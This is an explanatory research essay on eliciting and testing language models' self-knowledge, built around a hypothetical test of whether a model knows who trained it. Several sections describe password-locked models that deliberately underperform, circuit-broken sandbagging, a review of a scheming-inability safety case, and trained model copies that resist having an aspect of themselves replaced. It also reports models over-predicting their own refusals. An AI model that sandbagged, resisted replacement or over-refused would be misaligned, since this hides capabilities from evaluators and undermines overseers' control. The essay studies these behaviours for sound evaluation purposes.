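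The most convincing case for few-shot prompting comes from Andrew Lampinen's reply about nested grammar, in which a few examples in the prompt brought the models up to human level. In a sentence like "The keys that the man the dogs chase is holding are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models did well even on sentences nested more deeply than any the human participants had faced. A few examples can show a model what kind of task it is doing, but they are very unlikely to teach English agreement to a model that lacks it, so here they probably revealed an ability the models already had.

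That reasoning depends on how much the model has to know. Grammatical agreement is a rule that applies to endlessly many sentences, and a few examples show very little of it. But examples can supply all of a smaller fact, and they can also contain a pattern that lets the model succeed without using the knowledge being tested.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found such a regularity in experiments that seemed to show models reading their own activations. One experiment, by Li Ji-An and others, used short first-person statements, some of which described a moral wrong. The researchers sorted the statements into two groups according to a model's activations as it read them, showed the model statements with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which looked like access to its own internal state.

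Singh and colleagues ran a negative control, in which the supposed knowledge can't help. The original grouping came from a classifier trained to separate right from wrong in the activations. For the control, they shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the classifier. The new groups still depended on the activations, so a model that could read them might in principle have learned the grouping, but it no longer matched anything in the statements' meaning. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. For a second kind of grouping, they trained a simple classifier on the statements' word representations from before the model's first layer. This classifier matched or beat the model, so the examples had probably taught the model a pattern in the statements.

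The second control also worked on an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and others, in which a model received false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict which of three labels its activations had been given. The label depended on how strongly the activations favored the true or the false answer. With 30 examples, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time on one measure and 54% on the other. A classifier given only the representations of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. This proves that a shortcut existed and that the original experiment couldn't exclude it, but not that Llama used the same shortcut, because the classifier learned from up to 450 examples.

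A drop after shuffling could also mean that a model can report activations that correspond to something meaningful, such as wrongdoing, but not an arbitrary direction that no text describes. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude that the earlier success doesn't demonstrate access to internal states, without claiming that the models lack it.

### Training on other facts

Fine-tuning can fix problems that examples in a prompt can't, such as a strong habit of replying in the user's language. But it can also teach the model the fact being tested. If the tester trains the model on the French test with questions about boiling water, then tests it with questions about capital cities, the questions are new, but every training item that names company X has already taught the model that X means French.

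A held-out design leaves the tested fact out of the training. The tester might train the model on several hundred items about other self-facts, such as whether it can search the web without a tool, how much text it can read at once, and whether it is a program. True and false conditions should be equally common, and the languages should swap roles so that French doesn't always mean yes. The tester then asks about the developer, which no training item mentions. If the score rises from chance to 90%, the training may have taught the model to check a condition about itself, but it can't have directly supplied the developer's name.

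The training items may still reveal which company made the model. A limit on reading length, for example, could identify one company's model to anyone who has read the product descriptions. The tester can check for this by training company Y's model on the same items, including those that are false of it. If that model also starts to reply in French when the instruction names company X, the training revealed the answer.

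### Models with a known hidden ability

When a model fails a task, researchers ordinarily don't know beforehand whether it has a hidden ability that examples or fine-tuning could reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained a strong model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these password-locked models without using the password, to see how much of the ability came back.

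The experiments used four realistic tasks: writing code, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, and explaining what was wrong with code. The strong models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even by the standards of the time. The good demonstrations came from GPT-4 for code and math, and from reference answers for the other two tasks. The score was the share of problems a model got right, averaged over three runs.

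On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter such as "B" carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorize. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. That result is easier to explain if fine-tuning mostly disrupts the lock, because a model can learn little from poor answers.

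Recovery was also incomplete in several cases. On code explanations, the models never regained the performance they had with the password. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised performance above Llama-7B's own level but often left it far below the locked ability, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Training on a subject that had not been locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones.

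Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the locked model for right answers instead of showing it any. This worked for code when the model's visible attempts were sometimes right. On math, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it almost never gave a right answer to reward. Rewards have another problem when the task tests a self-fact, because rewarding a French reply on items that name company X teaches the model which company to claim.

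The authors doubted that their locks resemble natural failures. A password is a simple rule, whereas a real model might underperform for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The authors had also trained the strong models to be especially good at the tasks, which may have made the hidden ability easier to recover. In a check with tiny networks that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

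### Later tests of the same method

Researchers have since disagreed about which method reveals the most. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and others, compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. According to a forum summary, fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompting and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply for it) worked acceptably, and activation steering, which changes a model's activations but not its weights, didn't work. But *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that a better-targeted form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

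The same steering recovered nothing from models that researchers had locked by circuit breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal processing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) shows how much the kind of lock matters by comparing methods on two versions of Mistral, one of them trained to follow instructions, with each kind.

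| Accuracy after each method | Password, base | Password, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefilling the reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

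Five examples scored much higher than fine-tuning on the password-locked models, but recovered less than half as much as fine-tuning on the circuit-broken base model. Fine-tuning scores also varied between repeated runs. Training all the weights of the password-locked base model gave a mean score of 28.2%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. A tester who tried only one method once on one of these models could easily have concluded that a hidden ability was absent.

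*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have acquired or reasoning they do in the moment. Its locked models all came from a single Llama model. Success on artificial locks therefore supports only the conclusion that fine-tuning can bring out an ability when a simple learned rule is holding it back. A failure to bring out an ordinary model's knowledge of itself could still mean that the method didn't work on whatever was holding that knowledge back.

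### Counting what the training teaches

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it by measuring how much information the training supplies. They point out that a model can have the same score before training whether it lacks the ability or has it but never shows it. The two cases may differ in how many examples the model needs before it improves.

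Their measure uses the model's surprise at each correct answer, in bits. If the model gave the answer a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p, so an answer it considered 50% likely costs 1 bit. As the model trains, they record its surprise at each example just before it learns from that example. They then subtract the average surprise L of the fully trained model on new items:

EDL = (surprise₁ − L) + (surprise₂ − L) + … + (surpriseₙ − L)

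EDL stands for excess description length. It estimates how much the model took from the training examples that also helps on new ones.

Two hypothetical models start the French test at 1 bit per item, which is guessing, and end at 0.1 bit, which means they give the right language a probability of about 93%. The first reaches that level after 4 examples and the second after 400, and neither improves until then. The first has an EDL of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 bits and the second has an EDL of 400 × 0.9 = 360 bits, so the second had far more to learn.

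If the labels are random, training can't help on new items, so the surprise stays at about 1 bit throughout and the EDL is close to zero. This makes random labels a good negative control for fine-tuning. If a model's score on the real test rises after training on random labels, something other than the content of the examples caused the rise, perhaps practice with the format. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format has a separate, brief effect at the start of training, which is easy to confuse with gaining the ability.

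Experiments on larger models support the general idea. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, far too few to store much new skill, closed up to half of a pretrained model's performance gap.

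Model size matters as well. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that 29 worked solutions by a stronger model were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, while the 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions gained little or got worse. This doesn't show whether the smaller models lacked the ability or needed a different kind of training.

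Counting bits is much less useful for a self-fact. If sixteen companies are equally likely to have trained the model, naming the right one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Teaching the model who trained it could then take about as few bits as the 3.6 that elicited the answer above. Even a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, as it does in one of Donoway and colleagues' simplified models. When one demonstration brings back good code, the model must already have had the ability, because one demonstration can't teach programming. But it can teach a company's name, so the tester has to rely on facts left out of the training and on comparison with another model.

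### Two models, one record

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) built such a comparison for a different kind of fact about a model, how it would respond to a given prompt. For example, they might show a model the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and ask what the second character of its response would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the question and just continue the sentence. The model had to answer at once, without reasoning tokens.

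Before fine-tuning, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of prompts that the training hadn't included. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same examples. Both models had the same examples to learn from, so if Llama predicted its own behavior more accurately, the advantage would have to come from something else.

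| Which model's behavior | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

Running the comparison in both directions matters because a difference in general ability could explain one row but not both. The amount of data doesn't explain the results either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples and leveled off at 35.2%. Training on the record slightly changes a model's behavior, so the researchers had both models predict the already-trained Llama.

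Two more results make it less likely that Llama had just learned rules about itself. The training examples gave only its most likely answer, but its predictions also began to reflect how often it would give other answers. On one task, the average gap between the predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the other model trained on the same record of Llama's behavior reached only 21.3. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without any questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

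The comparison controls for what can be learned from the record, but it doesn't settle whether the model could consult its own behavior before the training. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model learns to simulate its response internally and then read off the property. A network by definition has the information needed to produce its own response, so the training may have created the habit of using that information. The low scores before training could mean that the model lacked the ability to consult its own behavior, or that it had the ability but didn't use it. The same question applies to the vector that Macar and colleagues trained to improve Gemma's detection of injected thoughts.

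The advantage was also narrow. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted properties of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer after "Are you sure?" slightly better than Llama did, by 76.5% to 74.5%. GPT-3.5's advantage over its rivals was only 0.8 points. The training didn't consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, apart from one that closely resembled it. A model that fails one of those tests after this training hasn't had a fair chance at it, because learning to predict the second character of a response didn't carry over.

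Singh and colleagues accept that the design gives the model access to something outsiders lack, but they note that a model can simulate a response without representing its own states. That matters for a theory of introspection, but a simulation is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the model can act on how it would behave.

The comparison needs a different interpretation when the test is about the developer's name, because another model could learn the name from the same text. The second model then serves as a check for leaks. If both models score well, the examples revealed the answer.

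### When training installs the self-knowledge

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, show how little training it can take to produce behavior that looks like self-knowledge. They trained separate copies of five open-weight models, teaching each copy one of five answers to what "I" refers to: its weights, a single running process, a whole family of models, a goal, or a set of preferences. A copy taught that it was its weights also learned that it would end when those exact numbers no longer existed anywhere.

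The researchers trained each copy on 1,200 short exchanges containing only statements of this kind. They removed any text that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment, and another model checked the result. Then they asked the copies to make choices. In one scenario, a maintainer proposed permanently replacing one aspect of the model while leaving everything else, including the quality of its work, the same.

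| What the copy learned that it is | Change in how often it rejected ending that aspect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 |
| One running process | +52 |
| A family of models | +27 |
| A goal | +8 |
| A set of preferences | +24 |

In this and a related task about what to carry over to a new system, 72 of 75 comparisons with the untrained model went in the direction expected from the training. The copies' resistance to losing the other aspects fell in 14 of 20 cases, so they didn't become protective in general. Their choices also followed finer consequences of what they had learned. A copy that identified with its weights approved handing its work to an identical system 74% of the time and to an unrelated one 18% of the time. For untrained models, the rates were 47% and 58%.

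The copies applied a claim about themselves to situations their training never mentioned, without having seen an example of the choice, which is impressive by the usual standards for a behavioral test. But all five claims worked on the same starting models, and a model can't be exclusively its weights and also exclusively its goal. The choices came from the statements the researchers wrote. There is no established fact about what "I" means for a language model that the training could have revealed.

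As a control, a tester can train one copy of the model on true statements about itself and another on false ones of the same kind, such as that company Y trained it, and then give both the French test. If both copies act on what they learned equally well, a correct answer from the first shows only that training can install a usable belief. If the model learns the true statements from far fewer examples, it may have started with some knowledge of them. But the real developer's name might just be more familiar, so the tester should also train a third copy on a false but equally familiar name.

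### Success that comes from the wrong cause

Training and examples can also raise a score by making the model more likely to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked for this bias in concept-injection experiments using 821 concepts with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With nothing injected, Qwen claimed to notice a thought in none of 30 trials, and Llama in none of 50.

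The measured false positive rate was zero, but with so few trials the true rate could have been as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. A more serious limit is that these controls show only what the model says when its activations are normal, and the injection itself might make a model more agreeable. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the injection and changed the question. Answers to plain questions with an obvious "no", such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, hardly changed. But questions that imitated the wording of the experiment did produce false claims. At one setting, Qwen affirmed 29% of the time that it had hands it could feel, and in 16.3% of its coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

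At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had. They had no evidence about the other model, so a "yes" at those layers was mostly a response to the style of question. At other layers, the models said "yes" about themselves much more often than in any of these controls, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do detect something there.

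The models seem to detect only that something is unusual. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases, and Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models could partly sense the content, their wrong guesses should resemble the injected concept. Putting the concept's name in the model's own earlier reply helped it name the concept much more than it helped it notice the injection, which again suggests that noticing and naming are separate processes. Counting only correct names would therefore miss many real detections, and counting every "yes" would credit the model with knowing more about its state than it does.

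Singh and colleagues tested the word "unusual" directly. They added a condition that used the prompt to push the model toward a concept without changing its activations, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had seemed to pass the ordinary experiment, with few false positives and a good share of detections, but both often labeled these prompt manipulations as injected thoughts.

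That mistake is partly understandable when the model can choose only between "injected thought" and "no injected thought", because somebody has in a sense planted an idea. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option for a manipulation through the text. With three options, Llama did about as well as chance and favored the answer that someone had changed its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They couldn't run the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey had tested. In the ordinary experiment, the models they did test had received credit for knowing "my activations were altered" on trials where "something here is odd" was just as true.

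The French test has the same kind of weakness. Suppose company X's model learns to answer in French whenever the prompt contains its maker's name, because the name often appears in its deployment prompts. It would pass every item without treating the condition as a question about itself. The control about the robot in a story would detect this.

### When several framings count as one

A tester who doesn't trust one wording can try several. If the model passes under wordings that share little except the fact they need, its success probably isn't due to a quirk of one wording. If it passes under some and fails under others, at least one wording is testing something besides the fact. If it fails under all of them, the result is harder to interpret, because all the wordings may contain the same obstacle.

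Suppose a model knows who trained it, but any framing of the question has a 30% chance of containing an obstacle that makes the model fail completely. If the obstacles in three framings are independent, the model fails all three because of them only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. A model that doesn't know who trained it fails all three almost every time, so three failures favor ignorance by about 37 to one. If the three framings share the same obstacle, the model that knows fails all three 30% of the time, and the failures favor ignorance by only about three to one, the same as a single failure would.

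| Framing of the French test | Addresses the model as "you" | Uses an "if" | Names company X |
|---|---|---|---|
| If company X trained you, answer in French | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If company X trained you, begin with "Certainly" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If you are one of company X's models, write in capitals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the passage meant for this assistant (one is for X's models, one for Y's) | No | No | Yes |
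| Tell the user where to report a fault in the language model behind this chat | No | No | No |

A model that mistakes "you" for a character in a game will fail all of the first three framings, even though they look different to a reader. They rule out little besides trouble with French. The last two are more informative because they remove several possible obstacles, but they also have weaknesses. For instance, the model may treat the two passages as background text or send the user to the company that built the app.

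In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald compared a short question about the model itself with a long prompt that showed a transcript of another model's conversation. At some layers, the model reported far more injections in itself than in the other model, and they took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They later wrote three long prompts about the model itself. One asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into it, another what it believed had happened, and the third what it could detect from its current internals. In the early layers, all three gave low detection rates, much like the prompt about the other model, so the earlier difference had come from prompt length.

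With the short prompt, the model often reports injections at those layers. Someone who had run only those three long versions would have seen all three fail and might have concluded that the model can't detect them. Lederman and Mahowald also tried a short question about another model. It produced many more false claims than the long one, though still often fewer than the short question about the model itself. They are now less confident in their original conclusion.

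Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that success can be misread too. They tested models with a conversational wording and an instruction-like wording. Whenever a model passed the two-option test under one of these wordings, it failed the three-option version under the same wording. Neither wording let a model distinguish an altered activation from an odd prompt, though passing the two-option test under both would have looked like confirmation.

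Trying many wordings also makes it easier to succeed by luck. A model that lacks the knowledge has about a 3% chance of getting at least 32 of 50 items right. If a tester tries ten wordings on separate items and reports the best score, the chance that at least one reaches 32 is 1 − 0.9675¹⁰, or about 28%. The tester can avoid this by choosing the best wording on one half of the items and reporting its score on the other half, where such a model again has only a 3% chance of succeeding.

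## How is a single failure diagnosed step by step?

A tester can check the possible causes of a failed French test in a fixed order. Suppose she runs 200 trials on a model that company X trained. The model should reply in French on the 100 trials that name company X and in English on the 100 that name another company. It gets 104 right, or 52%, but she would need at least 113 to conclude that it does better than guessing. All the numbers about this model are invented.

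| Reply | 100 items that name company X | 100 items that name another company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 30 | 74 | 104 |
| Refusal or question back | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Malformed answer | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong language | 36 | 2 | 38 |

### Reading the 96 failures

Before running new tests, the tester reads the failed replies. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends this because averages hide misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use.

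In some of the 40 refusals and questions, the model declines to discuss training. In others, it asks something like "Do you mean the bank, or the company behind the language model?" These questions show how the model read "you", so they should be counted separately from refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) points out that safety tests often score clarifying questions as refusals. The model declines or asks about as often when the item names company X (18 times) as when it names another company (22 times), so the name X doesn't seem to trigger these replies.

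Of the 18 malformed answers, 16 are responses to items that name company X, and each of these is a French sentence followed by an English translation. If the scorer accepts them, the number of company X items answered in French rises from 30 to 46. Whoever decides whether to accept them shouldn't see which company the item named, or they may be more lenient where it helps the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth took a similar precaution when they had a language model sort replies into categories, showing it only the reply and not the prompt.

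The 38 replies in the wrong language are almost all English replies to items that name company X. Although 52% looks like guessing, the model answered in French 30 times when French was right and only twice when it was wrong, a gap far too large for chance. This pattern doesn't yet show that the model knows who trained it, because the name alone could prompt French.

If the model explains its choices, the explanations can show where it went wrong. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) examines 44 failures by a model that had to decide whether to stop after reading some passages. In 28 of them, the model wrote that the passages didn't contain the answer and chose to stop anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models, which may notice that a question lacks necessary information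 and still give a definite answer. In the French test, a similar reply would name company X as the model's maker and continue in English. The tester should count that as a failure to act on the fact, not as ignorance of it.

### Six checks in order

The tester starts with the checks that give the model the least help and ends with the ones most likely to give the answer away. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is similar in spirit. It calls for a baseline and a pilot study, fixes for egregious failures, a thorough search of prompting techniques, and reports of both what worked and what didn't.

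She also needs fresh items that she doesn't look at until the end. NAAIMES suggests two to five items for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and 20% to 30% for the final score, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb. With 200 new items, she might use 4, 146 and 50.

The tester starts with the verbal test because it requires the fewest steps. She asks which company trained the language model writing the reply, and the model names company X in 41 of 50 tries. So it has stored the fact, or at least a stock phrase about its maker. If it had rarely named X, she would have checked whether it was deflecting the question or answering as a character before concluding that it didn't know.

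Next she runs the supplied-fact control, adding "Company X trained you" to the prompt and leaving the rule, the languages and the scoring unchanged. The model now answers in French on 62% of the items that name company X and 3% of the others. It can follow the rule, but 62% is roughly the best she can expect in this format from a model that knows the fact perfectly, so she should compare the original 30% with 62%, not with 100%.

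Supplying a fact gives the model information and also signals that it matters. The tester can separate these two effects by hiding the fact among a dozen irrelevant ones, so that the model still has to pick it out. The tester can also say falsely that company Y trained the model. If the model still switches to French when the item names company X, it is relying on something it learned earlier.

The control can also reveal a second obstacle. In Ackerman's game, the list nearly solved self-knowledge for the more capable models, but it raised their average on telling teammates from opponents only from 60.9% to 76.6%. Missing information was therefore not the only problem in that part of the game.

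For the third check, the tester keeps the rule and replaces the self-fact with an ordinary one, as in "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, answer in French." Half of the items are false, such as one naming Sydney as the capital. The model answers in French on 64% of the true items and 2% of the false ones, much as it did with the supplied fact. Its failure to reach 100% therefore has little to do with whether the fact is about the model. It may be reluctant to answer an English speaker in French. If it had done well here and badly with the supplied fact, the tester would suspect the word "you" or a trained reluctance to discuss its maker.

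The fourth check uses paraphrases that change one thing at a time. Replacing "you" with "the language model that is writing this reply" hardly changes the result, and the model answers in French on 32% of the items that name company X. Replacing French with the opening word "Certainly" raises the share of correct signals on those items to 45%, which fits the idea that the model is reluctant to use French. She also runs the control about the robot in a story. The model answers in French 3% of the time there, so the name X alone doesn't trigger the French answers.

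Fifth, she restores the original wording and lets the model reason before it answers. It now answers in French on 57% of the items that name company X and 2% of the others, nearly as well as when the prompt supplied the fact. The model already had the fact, but usually couldn't use it without reasoning first. She can stop here because this explains most of the failure.

She would need the sixth check only if the first five hadn't explained the failure. It gives the model solved examples built on other facts about itself. This check comes last because the examples can leak the answer, so she would also have to try them on another company's model.

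| Check | If the model does well | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal test | It has stored the fact, or a stock phrase about its maker | It lacks the fact, deflects the question or answers as a character |
| Supplied-fact control | It can do the rest of the task, so the original failure came from storing, retrieving or noticing the fact | A later step fails, so the original score says little about the self-fact |
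| Same rule with a world fact | It can follow the rule and will switch languages | The rule or the switch is an obstacle |
| Paraphrases | The original wording was an obstacle, unless French also increased on the other items | These wordings don't help, or they share an obstacle |
| Reasoning allowed | It has the fact but needed room to use it | Too little reasoning is probably not the cause |
| Examples from other self-facts | It has the fact but didn't see that it mattered, unless the examples leaked it | Ignorance is the leading explanation, if the model passed the supplied-fact and world-fact controls |

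### Separating knowledge from willingness

Some of these changes may only make the model more likely to reply in French, whichever company an item names. We can check for this with signal detection theory, which helped to interpret Gemma's reports of injected thoughts. In the French test, a hit is a French reply to an item that names company X, and a false alarm is a French reply to an item that names another company.

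d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

As before, z is a position on the bell curve (z(2%) is −2.05, for example), and d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of item apart. The new number, c, is the criterion, which measures how much evidence the model needs before it answers in French. A positive c means a bias against answering in French, and a negative c means a bias toward it.

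Suppose the tester compares the original wording with a more insistent one, and counts every reply that isn't in French as English.

| Wording | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 2% | 64% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| More insistent | 60% | 25% | 67.5% | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The insistent wording doubles the hits and slightly raises accuracy, but the original wording separates the items better as measured by d′. The insistent wording mostly makes the model more likely to write French on both kinds of item. This comparison is uncertain, because with 100 items of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.1 to 1.3, which includes zero. The formulas also assume that the evidence for both kinds of item follows bell curves of equal width, which the tester can't check from one pair of rates.

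If the model gives no false alarms, the z-score of the false-alarm rate is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. To avoid this, Gupta and Tanwisuth use a loglinear correction, which in its usual form adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. With 30 hits, the corrected d′ is 2.06 with no false alarms and 1.45 with two. So two replies out of 200 change d′ by as much as the difference between the two wordings.

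Gupta and Tanwisuth also provide evidence that rewording a prompt mostly changes a model's willingness. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, and counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit. The average criterion, c, was 0.302 when the prompt told models to refuse harmful requests and 0.553 when it told them to answer directly where possible, and it was lower under the refusal prompt in all 13 models. Average d′ differed less. It was highest, at 2.46, for prompts that told models to answer, compared with 2.25 for prompts that told them to rely on evidence, and most other pairs of prompts didn't differ reliably. More explicit prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination. The evidence is much better for the ten open-weight models, because the three proprietary ones received only 28 to 30 requests each. Refusing a request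 isn't the same as using a self-fact, but if a new wording produces more French, much of the gain may come from a change in c.

### Do models foresee their own refusals?

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used the same formulas to study whether models can predict their own refusals, which researchers can check. The study used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Each of four models first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction. A hit is a predicted refusal that happened, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't.

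| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama predicts its own refusals least accurately, but by d′ it separates the requests it will refuse from the rest better than GPT-5.2 does. Its accuracy is low because it predicts refusal far too readily. Sonnet 4 has a milder version of this bias, and 60 of its 63 wrong predictions were refusals that didn't happen. Llama's published figures are slightly inconsistent, though they all indicate a strong bias. Its d′ and c imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, while its accuracy on requests it almost never refused implies about 31%.

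Predictions were much worse on requests that a model refused only some of the time. GPT-5.2's predictions were 96.4% accurate for requests it practically never refused, but 66.0% accurate for those it refused in 20% to 40% of attempts. Part of that drop is unavoidable. With three versions of each request, the model typically refused a request in the 20% to 40% range once and answered it twice, so always predicting that it would answer would be right about two-thirds of the time. Gondil accepts that such variable behavior is harder to predict and doesn't treat the drop by itself as a failure of introspection.

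Gondil also reports that GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 to 0.51 between these two sets of requests, but the 1.78 probably means little. If a model refused no requests in a set, there are no refusals to predict, so the hit rate is undefined and d′ depends on the value substituted for it. A substituted hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 3.6% give a d′ of 1.80, close to the reported 1.78.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. The tester must likewise decide how to count the 18 malformed answers in the French test, and can report the score both ways, as Gondil did for refusals.

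A high d′ in this study may come from knowing which requests are harmful, because any well-informed observer could predict many of the refusals. Gondil's protocol doesn't include predictions by another model. A control from *Strangers to Themselves* would help. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior, and also asked each question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model predicts its refusals no better when the question is about itself, the prediction needn't rest on a self-fact. For the French test, the tester can ask which company trained a typical AI assistant and see whether the model names company X just as often.

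### How far a failure should change the tester's mind

Suppose a different model answers in French equally often on both kinds of item, so that its d′ is close to zero. To decide how much this counts against the fact being present, the tester can use Bayes' rule, which combines her earlier belief with how often models with and without the fact would fail the test:

P(fact | failure) = P(failure | fact) × P(fact) / [P(failure | fact) × P(fact) + P(failure | no fact) × P(no fact)]

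Say she starts out 70% confident that the model has the fact, perhaps because its developer's name is all over its training text. She first gives it a crude test, with one wording, no room to reason and a strict scorer. A model with the fact would fail this test 40% of the time. A model without it would fail 90% of the time and otherwise pass through luck or a leak. After a failure, her confidence is

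0.40 × 0.70 / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.28 / 0.55 ≈ 51%.

She then gives the model a well-elicited test, with separate counts for refusals, several wordings and room to reason. A model with the fact would fail this one only 5% of the time, while a model without it would still fail 90% of the time. Starting from 51%, another failure leaves her at

0.05 × 0.51 / (0.05 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.49) ≈ 5%.

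The 5% failure rate matters most here, and the controls are the best source for it. If the model passes nearly every time once the prompt supplies the fact, the rest of the task rarely causes a failure. But the model doesn't have to retrieve a fact it is given, so the control can make the test look more reliable than it is. If a model that has the fact would fail the well-elicited test 20% of the time, the second failure lowers her probability that the model has the fact to about 19%.

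The calculation also assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons, but tests, like framings, can share an obstacle. If the three crude tests were independent, failing all of them would lower her estimate from 70% to about 17%. If a model with the fact fails all three for one shared reason, such as answering as a character, her estimate falls only to slightly above 50%, about the same as after one failure.

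Real tests share flaws in ways that are hard to measure. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. For each piece of evidence, including failed tests of situational awareness, they asked whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They reported categories from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" instead of publishing numerical estimates, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. A tester with a single French test has the same difficulty, so the 51% and 5% are useful mainly for showing which of her assumptions affect the answer most.

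### Can a new excuse always rescue the model?

Critics can object that this procedure never ends, because a defender can always blame a seventh factor, then an eighth.

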